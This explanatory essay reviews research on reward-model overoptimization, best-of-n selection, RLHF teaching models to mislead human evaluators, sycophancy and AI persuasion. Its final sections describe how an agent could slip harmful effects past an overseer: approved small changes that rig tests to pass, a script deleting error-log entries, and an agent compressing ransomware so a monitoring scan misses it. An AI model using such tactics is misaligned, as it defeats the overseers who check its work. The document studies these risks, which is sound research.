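An overrated option can still be a good one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that equals the true value plus an independent error, both following a bell curve. If the two vary equally, half of any extra score is real and half is error. As the number of options rises, the agent's choice gets more overrated, but it also gets better. With more hotels to choose from, Nadia would get a nicer one, though it would fall further short of what she expected. More options would make the outcome worse only if the errors behaved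 differently.

Huge errors may be more common than they would be under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds *x* points is 1/*x*². On average, one option in *N* then has an error above √*N*, so the largest error among *N* options will be roughly √*N* points. That is about 3 points for ten options, 100 points for 10,000 and 10²⁵ points for 10⁵⁰. With errors like these, cutting the number of options makes the largest error much smaller.

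Heavy-tailed errors also change what kind of option wins. A very high score requires either a very good option or a very large error. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values and are independent of them, a large error is much more likely to be the cause. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, as the required score rises, the options that reach it become no better on average than options picked at random. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the options that reach the required score keep getting better as it rises.

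To find out which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to random strings of tokens, and that one of them also gave to replies from a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, although one set of random strings was ambiguous. A search for overrated strings achieved only small gains, with strings that the chat model would almost never write. This is mildly reassuring, but the rarest errors are the ones that matter here, and the researchers could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

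Even light-tailed errors can lead to poor choices if they depend on quality. Suppose an evaluator scores excellent and terrible hotels exactly but overrates and underrates mediocre ones equally often, sometimes by a lot. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, but with enough hotels to choose from, the highest scores all go to mediocre ones. Kwa and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind and say that real errors probably depend on quality.

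Counting options can also overstate the risk of large errors, because similar options tend to get similar errors. Changing a comma rarely changes how Nadia rates a message. If the 10³⁰⁰ plausible messages fell into a million groups, and she made the same error on every message in a group, the bound would be 5.3σ instead of 37σ. Nobody knows how many such groups there are for a real evaluator.

A similar assumption affects the most pessimistic mathematical result about large sets of options. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to provide before a very capable agent could safely maximise a score for outcomes. The agent cannot achieve most particular outcomes, so the designers have to identify many good ones before it is likely to be able to achieve one. For an agent that maintains a company's software,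 Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They also consider outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the amount of information needed could still be prohibitive, but they leave more realistic kinds of similarity for later work. The theorem covers scores for outcomes, which they distinguish from scores for actions themselves, as when an agent learns to imitate people. The result therefore counts against searching for the best-scoring future more than against choosing single actions.

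### Errors that add up and errors that interact

The formula gives a largest error of 2.1σ for ten buttons and 15σ for 50-step plans, a sevenfold advantage for single actions. However, an agent that chooses single actions makes 50 choices, and the evaluator can overrate each of them.

Suppose the evaluator scores a plan by adding up the scores of its steps. Let *v*ₜ(*a*) be the true value of action *a* at step *t*, and *e*ₜ(*a*) the error in its score. A plan of *T* steps then scores

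[*v*₁(*a*₁) + *e*₁(*a*₁)] + [*v*₂(*a*₂) + *e*₂(*a*₂)] + … + [*v*ₜ(*a*ₜ) + *e*ₜ(*a*ₜ)], with *t* = *T* in the last term

Each action affects only its own term in the total, so the plan with the highest total consists of the highest-scored action at every step. An agent that chooses one action at a time picks the same plan, so searching through all the plans does not exploit the evaluator more than choosing single actions does.

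Suppose Nadia's trip takes five steps, with ten equally good options at each, and all the errors are independent. Her assistant's choice is overrated by an average of 1.54σ at each step, or 7.7σ for the whole trip. These averages are the same whether the assistant compares 50 actions or 100,000 itineraries, because the itineraries only recombine the same 50 errors.

The sevenfold advantage comes from using σ for both the typical error of a whole plan and that of a single step. If a plan's error is the sum of 50 independent step errors, each of typical size σ, its typical size is √50σ, or about 7.1σ. The bound for the best plan is 15 times this, or 107σ. The bound for 50 separate choices is 50 × 2.1σ, which is also 107σ when the 2.1 is not rounded.

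Searching whole plans is worse only if some errors come from combinations of steps. For example, a program that scores itineraries might have a bug that adds 30 points whenever the flight and the hotel belong to the same loyalty scheme.

| Itinerary | Flight score | Hotel score | Mistaken bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best flight, best hotel | 80 | 70 | 0 | 150 |
| Partner flight, partner hotel | 70 | 65 | 30 | 165 |

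An assistant that compares complete itineraries picks the partner flight and hotel. One that chooses step by step takes the best flight, because it scores 80 and the partner flight scores 70, and can then no longer get the bonus.

Choosing step by step doesn't always avoid the bug. If the partner flight happened to be the best one even without the bonus, the assistant would book it, and would then choose the partner hotel because the bonus would raise its score to 95. The assistant would also end up with the bonus if the program scored each flight by predicting the final total, since the partner flight would then score highest. Foresight approval can teach multi-step exploitation for the same reason.

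With errors of this kind, searching more plans leads to a much more overrated choice. Suppose each of the 100,000 itineraries has its own independent error of typical size σ, and they are otherwise equally good. An assistant that searches all of them picks one that is overrated by about 4.4σ. An assistant that makes the first four choices without seeing these errors has only ten itineraries left at the last step, so its pick is overrated by 1.54σ. With 50 steps, the overrating rises to about 15σ for the assistant that searches every itinerary but stays at 1.54σ for the one that chooses step by step.

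The case for single actions is therefore strongest when an exploit depends on a combination of steps that each look unremarkable. That case doesn't apply to the words inside a message, because Nadia judges a recommendation as a whole, and a claim in the first paragraph can change how she reads the third. An agent that chooses a whole message at once can look for combinations of words that mislead her, just as a planner can look for combinations of steps.

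### How many options the agent actually compares

No agent could compare 10⁵⁰ plans or 10³⁰⁰ messages one by one. If Nadia's assistant writes 16 drafts without considering how she will rate them, then sends the one she would rate highest, only the errors in her ratings of those 16 matter, not the number of messages it could have written. If those errors are independent and normal, the chosen draft is overrated by at most 1.77σ on average. With a billion drafts, the average would still be no more than 6.4σ.

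Shah's question about how the agent came up with its candidates matters here. If the assistant writes a single draft by working out what Nadia would love to hear, it has already done a search, even though it never compares two finished messages. A search has also already taken place if the assistant's training selected for high ratings.

A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that a sensible agent would judge its search method as well as its options. It would foresee that searching every plan for the highest score would find one that fools its evaluator, so it would search differently. Replying to a similar argument, Shah objected that this works only if the agent cares about something besides the score, because otherwise it has no reason to regard the evaluator as mistaken. The person who had made that argument agreed.

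Researchers often measure selection by how far it changes the agent's behaviour. If *Q*(*x*) is the probability of reply *x* before selection and *P*(*x*) is its probability afterwards, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]

It is zero if selection changes nothing. In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* replies independently and an evaluator picks the one with the highest score. The divergence is then

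*D* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

A reply's rank *u* is the share of ordinary replies that score lower. Before selection, all ranks between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For the winner to have rank *u*, the other *n* − 1 replies must all rank lower, which makes that rank *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The formula is the average logarithm of this factor for the winner. It is exact if no two replies can tie, and otherwise the divergence is smaller.

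| Replies compared (*n*) | Divergence (*D*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The divergence can replace the number of options in the earlier bound. Aouad and colleagues prove that if true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, selection with divergence *D* can't raise the average true value by more than σ√(2*D*). The same bound applies to the evaluator's errors if they follow a bell curve among ordinary replies. Selection with a divergence of 10 then can't raise the average error by more than 4.5 standard deviations, however long the replies are and however the agent finds them. This partly answers Shah, because training and clever drafting both count towards the divergence.

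Kwa and colleagues show that the bound fails for heavy-tailed errors. Suppose one message in a trillion is overrated by a million points, and the assistant learns to send such a message once in 10,000 times. Its average score rises by 100 points, but the divergence is less than 0.002 because the assistant otherwise behaves as before, so a limit on divergence would barely restrict the change. A quantilizer would prevent it, because it caps how much more likely any message can become, and the overrated messages have become 100 million times as likely.

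Divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods of selection. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-*n* selection for a similar improvement. They point out that a model can change in ways that affect neither the score nor the true value, while a small, targeted change can matter a great deal.

### Selecting single replies with a reward model

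Best-of-*n* experiments come close to testing the counting argument directly. The agent's only action is to give one reply, so any exploitation the researchers find is single-step, and they know exactly how many replies the agent compared.

In the classic experiment, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict the large model's preferences, then used the smaller models to select a language model's replies. As the selection got stronger, the large model's scores first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

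For best-of-*n* selection, the change in the true score fitted the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √*D*

Here α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how much the evaluator's flaws reduce that benefit later. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 replies, then found that it still worked with 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

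Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the true value would have kept rising if the errors were of that kind. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that strong selection leads to replies unlike the ones the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that errors and quality are related, because the reward models they examined seemed to have light tails.

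More recent work suggests that the fall is common but not universal. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the true value under best-of-*n* selection changes direction at most once as *n* grows. They call this the "inevitability" of reward hacking, but their theorem also allows the true value to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a designer who knows the true value of some sample replies can use them to look for the best *n* and avoid going past it.

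Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the fall on questions with known answers, so they didn't need a second reward model as a proxy for correctness. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

| Questions | Highest accuracy at any *n* | Accuracy at *n* = 512 |
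|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 |

These losses are large for so few options. An agent with eight possible actions at each step has 512 plans after three steps. If the evaluator is poor, its errors can do serious damage even with a few hundred options, and choosing a single action doesn't prevent this.

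Like Gao and colleagues, Yu and colleagues blame unusual answers. They trained a second model on typical answers to school mathematics questions and used it to lower the scores of atypical ones. Accuracy on similar questions then peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent with 512 answers to choose from. On the reasoning questions, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, with 22.1 per cent correct. This suggests that the reward model was very bad at scoring answers to those questions, so the collapse to 1.7 per cent may be less severe with other evaluators. But the results also show that the agent can compare just as many options and do much less harm if the evaluator gives unfamiliar ones lower scores.

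*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. Best-of-*n* selection with the right *n* is optimal for producing replies that beat others as often as possible, but it can still exploit the evaluator if *n* is too large. The paper proposes a version that keeps replies closer to the model's usual ones, so that comparing more of them does not make the result worse.

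The right amount of selection depends on how much data the evaluator was trained on. Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, trained reward models on *M* comparisons made by a much larger reward model, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. They had 8,192 replies to each of 128 requests and recorded the highest true score that best-of-*n* selection reached. This peak rose roughly in proportion to √(ln *M*). A curve based on ln *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, and both fitted much better than curves proportional to *M* or √*M*.

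Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simple model that treats choosing a reply as choosing among independent draws from a bell curve, with limited information about which draw is best. In that model, the useful amount of divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the possible gain by about 40 per cent. Collecting more comparisons is therefore a slow way to make much stronger selection safe. However, the experiment measured the best result at any *n*, so it is weaker evidence of how bad results get when selection goes too far.

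Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some score containing very little information about what the designers want will still lead to better results than the best uninformed behaviour, if the agent pursues it weakly enough. But they don't show how a designer would work out how hard the agent should pursue the score without knowing the true values.

In all these experiments, the language model wrote its replies without trying to deceive the evaluator, and the overrated ones were found through selection alone. Gao and colleagues say their models were not capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warn that their formulas may fail for models that are.

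## What single messages have done to human and automated evaluators

Those experiments used reward models in place of people. Other researchers have measured how people respond to messages shaped by training or selection. Much of their evidence comes from ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot trained on human ratings is much like an agent that chooses one action at a time.

### One reply, one score

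After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good replies and then on people's preferences. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

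In the simplest case, the chatbot receives a request, writes one reply and gets one score. It writes the reply token by token, but the score covers the finished text, so the whole reply is a single action. There are no later rewards, so any exploitation this training produces is single-step, and MONA would make no difference.

Unlike the agent in Turner's objection, a chatbot trained with RLHF may never reason about its evaluator. Its scores come from a reward model rather than directly from people. A reply that exploits the reward model may look absurd to a person, who can then reject it. To mislead people too, the reply has to exploit a weakness they share with the reward model. Shared weaknesses are likely because the reward model learned from people's choices.

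### Convincing answers that are no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, another model wrote a program to solve a problem.

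The researchers then asked people whether the models' outputs were correct, without telling them which outputs came from before or after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

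For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgements from people who evaluated arguments about similar passages without a time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how the students checked programs. Because the students usually wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

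The table's middle column gives the percentage of all judgements that were wrong. The last column gives the percentage of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
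| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

People approved of more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Before RLHF, the reading model already invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. After RLHF, it invented statistics that people found authoritative. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

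The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier program.

The evaluators seem to have been as careful after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

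However, these evaluators were easy to mislead. A passage of 5,000 tokens is more than 3,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes, and the evaluators were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even before RLHF. It is also unsurprising that a model rewarded for passing simple tests learns to pass them. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because that reward came from ordinary users' preferences and nobody had designed it for this task. But the researchers did not test experts or give people more time, so the experiment does not show how a careful evaluator would have done.

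Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs by examining the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly for other researchers on a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. Shah wanted evaluators to see more of how an agent thinks, but this will only help if they can recognise the signs of a misleading answer.

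### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot can also earn an undeserved rating through sycophancy, which MONA does not address. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested. One of these, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user questioned its answers.

To find out whether raters encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies. They used a language model to label how the two replies in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness, friendliness or agreement with the user. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the rater preferred. But no single feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to favour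 truthful replies.

The researchers then tested how people respond to misleading replies chosen through much more stringent selection. They collected 266 misconceptions and told a chatbot to agree with each one convincingly. The chatbot wrote 4,096 replies per misconception, and a reward model picked the best. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, compared that reply with a truthful one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

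This experiment bears on Turner's objection, which requires a misleading message to beat every honest one. In it, a good honest reply was available and usually won. But the reward model had selected the misleading replies for their general quality rather than their effect on these workers. A more capable agent might have found misleading replies that worked better on them.

Newer evidence suggests that much of sycophancy comes from training done before human ratings are used, though researchers have often blamed the ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They measured how often each version gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image when giving personal advice.

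Nine comparisons covered three models and three measures of sycophancy. In all nine, the model that had learned only from text and example replies was already at least 92 per cent as sycophantic as it was after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase was in Tülu 3, whose rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent. In another model, SmolLM3, the rate of giving up correct answers fell from 53.4 to 48.0 per cent.

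The preferences may also be less biased than they look. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds, across three collections of human comparisons, that the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But in many pairs the two replies were equally validating, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

A sycophantic chatbot may therefore have copied the habit from its training examples rather than learned it by exploiting its raters. This doesn't show that strong selection for high ratings would be harmless, because in preference training the three models that Yang and colleagues studied learned from fixed pairs of replies and did not search for new ones that a reward model would score highly. Wen and colleagues provide better evidence of exploitation, because they compared the same model before and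 after it was trained to get high scores.

### When the evaluator is a model

Automated judges are cheaper than people, so developers use them for far more evaluations. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 on replies to the misconceptions. When the honest reply was a bare correction, the reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 95 per cent of the time. When the honest reply explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45 per cent of the time. The success of a misleading message therefore depends partly on how good the honest alternative is.

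In a further test, the reward model chose among 4,096 replies from a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, though some of the replies were truthful anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always preferred the truth would still have chosen a sycophantic reply about 25 per cent of the time, because no truthful one was available. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time, so a truthful one was available in about two-thirds of those cases.

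The reward model did better when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it was judging. This made the model harder to exploit without reducing the number or length of the replies.

Selecting replies with a flawed judge doesn't always make the flaw worse. Choosing among up to 32 ordinary replies with the Claude 2 reward model made the chosen replies less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, by contrast, the chatbot became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to flatter their work. The reward model scored other things highly besides sycophancy, so the result depended on how the developers used the scores.

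Very short replies have also won undeserved scores from automated judges, so limiting the length of a message isn't always enough to protect them.

### Messages chosen by an audience

A company that sells through AI-written messages may train its system on whatever customers respond to. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this in sales, elections and social media. A small language model read a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two messages from it. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose one. El and Zou trained the small model to write more like the message most of them chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

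The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check them against the original description, biography or article. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Once the models were trained, El and Zou used a larger model to look for false claims in messages about new products, candidates and events. The table gives the percentage of messages in which the larger model found false claims.

| Task | Small model | Before training | Trained on choices | Also trained on thoughts |
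|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. With these included, harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most of the increases look large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. For example, false claims in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, but appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of them.

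False claims increased even though choosing the better of two messages is very weak selection. If exaggerated messages are chosen slightly more often, the next version of the model will exaggerate slightly more, even if it never plans to deceive anyone.

But the results don't show that audiences chose the messages because of the false claims. After training on choices, Qwen's sales messages beat the untrained version's only about 50.1 per cent of the time, though false claims had risen by more than half. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their false claims became rarer.

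El and Zou checked one result with people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales messages over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. The figure in the simulation was 55.9 per cent, so the simulated audience was a good guide to what people would choose. The trained model made false claims in only 0.32 per cent more of its messages. Even if every one of those turned a loss into a win, they would explain only about 0.3 points of a gain of about 6. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing, unless the larger model missed many false claims.

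### One message against a conversation

Persuasion experiments measure more directly how much a message can change people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues. Each message was 150 to 250 words, about the length of the three-paragraph descriptions that worry Turner. Nearly 26,000 people each read one message or none before giving an opinion.

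A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for. No model was significantly more persuasive than the messages human researchers wrote for comparison, and some small models did about as well as the best models of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that even a model a hundred times the size they assumed for the largest one would add only about 1.25 points.

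This suggests that making models larger won't by itself make single messages much more persuasive. But nobody had trained these models to persuade. In an earlier version of the same study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling for such messages at around 12 points and warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

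The messages' effects also varied, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points after excluding differences between issues and between models. If these effects follow a bell curve, an agent that could predict each one perfectly would move opinion by about 11 points on average with the best of ten messages, and by about 17 with the best of a thousand. No agent can predict this well, so these figures show only how much an agent might gain by choosing its message carefully.

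In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. In some conversations, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. Selecting replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of the conversation for open models with only basic chat training, and slightly reduced the share of accurate claims. It added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar.

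The same study compared single 200-word messages with conversations, which averaged seven turns. Conversations were 41 per cent more persuasive than a single message for GPT-4o and 52 per cent more persuasive for GPT-4.5. Limiting these models to one message therefore preserved about two-thirds of the persuasive effect of a whole conversation.

However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which studied controversial issues in the United States, did not find that interactive messages or messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If that is right, limiting an agent to one message may give even less protection than the British results suggest.

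The strongest results on AI persuasion all come from conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including elite debaters who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual human persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI systems' average.

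In that study, the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they provided. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to messages of human length at human speed, their effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30 per cent, and they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The limited systems took as many turns as before, so fewer turns don't explain the drop. The result gives some support to restricting how much an evaluator reads, but the researchers changed length and speed together and can't say how much each mattered.

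People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, but this doesn't show that lying gave the AI systems an advantage. In the earlier conversational study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it did not become significantly more persuasive. Telling models to use plenty of facts, however, made several of them both more persuasive and less accurate. An evaluator who is impressed by detail may therefore reward false detail, even if the agent is not trying to deceive.

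### Changing an opinion and winning approval

A message that shifts average opinion by 6 points can change the order of options that were already close, but it is unlikely to make an obviously bad or harmful one look good. Suppose Nadia would score the Alfama at 70 and the Chiado at 66 if both hotels were described honestly. A message that adds 6 points to the Chiado's score brings it to 72, so she chooses the worse hotel. But if the assistant asks for her email password, a request she would normally score at 5, the same shift raises the score only to 11.

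Some people's views can shift much more than the average. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of the people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to a person. However, these were policy questions on which reasonable people disagree, and participants lost nothing by changing sides. We also can't infer much from these figures about how many would have changed their minds after a single message.

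An agent that knows its evaluator well might do better than these averages suggest, since it only has to persuade one person. So far, tailoring messages to individuals has made little difference. In the British conversational experiments, giving models personal information, including people's initial views and sometimes their age and politics, added less than half a point on average. But an agent that watched the same evaluator score thousands of its proposals could learn much more about that person than these models were told.

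Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to measuring a decision when they gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. After a conversation with an AI system, people gave an average of 21 pence more than people who had talked about something unrelated. Professional fundraisers raised donations by only about 7 pence. So persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say, but the sum was small and the cause was good. Someone deciding whether to release an unfamiliar DNA sequence would have more reason to be careful.

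Most of the AI conversations' effect on opinion also faded. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But actions usually go ahead soon after someone approves them, so an evaluator's later second thoughts don't help much if the action can't be undone.

The people in these experiments also had little chance to evaluate carefully. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes, and the crowd workers who compared replies about misconceptions could not look anything up. El and Zou's participants chose between sales messages for products they had no particular need to investigate, and the people in the persuasion experiments were there to give their opinions, not to detect lies. A careful evaluator could ask for sources, consult an expert, compare several options and refuse to approve anything it could not check.

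The agents were limited as well. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on scores made models better at misleading people, but those models were small and had no information about who would judge them. The leading models in the persuasion experiments were more capable, but they argued for a political position or a donation, not for approval of a harmful action. None of these studies has tested the case Turner's objection is about, in which a far more capable agent optimises a message against a careful evaluator.

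## When one action contains a plan, and when approved actions add up to one

The messages in those experiments could only influence the people and models that read them. A program that a coding agent writes can also take actions itself, and keep taking them long after the evaluator has approved the program.

Suppose a coding agent maintains a hotel's booking website, and an engineer called Tomas approves or rejects each of its actions. Some guests have paid twice for the same room, and Tomas asks the agent to fix the problem.

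### Programs, delegates and long documents

The agent could send Tomas one command at a time to read the payment code, change a line and run the tests, and he could check each one. Or it could send him a 200-line script that does all of this, then checks the website every hour and corrects any errors it finds. The script is still one action, because the agent does nothing else until Tomas responds. But once the script is running, it can wait for new information and react to it without Tomas checking each step.

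Farquhar and colleagues suspect that several steps are usually harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the agent can react to what happens in between. A script can contain those reactions in a single step. With ten independent yes-or-no conditions, it can take 1,024 paths, and Tomas may not trace them all. One path might delete entries from the error log when it gets too long. Tomas could correctly predict that the script will keep the log short and approve it for that reason, without noticing that it does so by deleting entries. MONA would then reinforce the script, even though training ignores everything that happens after he approves it.

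The best reply is that the designers, not the agent, decide what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Tomas could let scripts run only on a copy of the website, and review every change to the real one as a separate action. He can also read and test a script before it changes anything, which he can't do with choices the agent has yet to make. Banning some actions, such as permanently deleting files, would help too. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a safe set of actions is hard to define, because there are usually many ways to do the same thing in the real world.

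This reply works less well when the agent delegates the job to another agent. Tomas can't test all the ways another agent might carry out an instruction as brief as "Keep the error log short". Filan, who raised the problem of delegation in his interview with Lindner, considered a rule against approving it, but doubted that evaluators could always recognise delegation, since even talking to a friend can set someone else to work on a goal. Tomas could restore the boundary by requiring the second agent to bring its own actions to him, but he would lose much of the time that delegation saves, and he couldn't demand the same of an outside company.

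A long document can have a similar effect. If the agent writes a plan for replacing the payment system and Tomas's colleagues follow it for six months, his one approval covers all of that work. His colleagues can stop at any stage, so Christiano's point about watching a plan unfold applies here, but only if they judge each stage for themselves and don't assume that Tomas has settled the matter.

### Approved steps that add up to something else

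Tomas could insist on small changes, but small changes can combine. Over several weeks he approves three:

1. The agent moves the correct answers for the payment tests into a separate file, where they are easier to update.
2. It lets the testing program write to the folder that contains this file, so that the program can save its logs there.
3. It adds a nightly job that replaces old test data with the website's latest output.

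Each change has an ordinary purpose, but together they mean the website is tested against its own earlier output. If it charges a guest twice today, a double charge will be the expected result tomorrow, and every test will pass. Tomas would have refused these changes as a single proposal.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass credit for the successful tests back to all three changes, teaching the agent to make them. One-step training removes that reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a more dangerous example, in which an agent learning to make money on a computer starts emailing people ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The agent's developers didn't foresee this, but their routine scan of outgoing code detects it. If they use the scan as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scan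 misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. They argue that MONA would not teach the agent to compress the code, because compressed code looks no more useful to the evaluator than uncompressed code. This assumes that the evaluator has no other reason to prefer compressed code, such as smaller attachments.

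One-step training still rewards an agent for exploiting whatever its earlier steps left behind. Filan noticed this in the loan experiment, where the MONA agent was rewarded for each correct decision and so had a reason to use any trace of nationality in its own summary. He imagined an agent that thinks of dragons when an applicant is Welsh, because of the one on the Welsh flag, and accidentally lets this affect its wording. The MONA agent didn't learn to use such traces. Lindner suspected that the training was too weak, or the model too poor at decoding, and thought that stronger training might still produce the exploit. He also thought such an accident was much more likely when the exploit needs only one bit of information, as it did here, than when it needs a complicated message.

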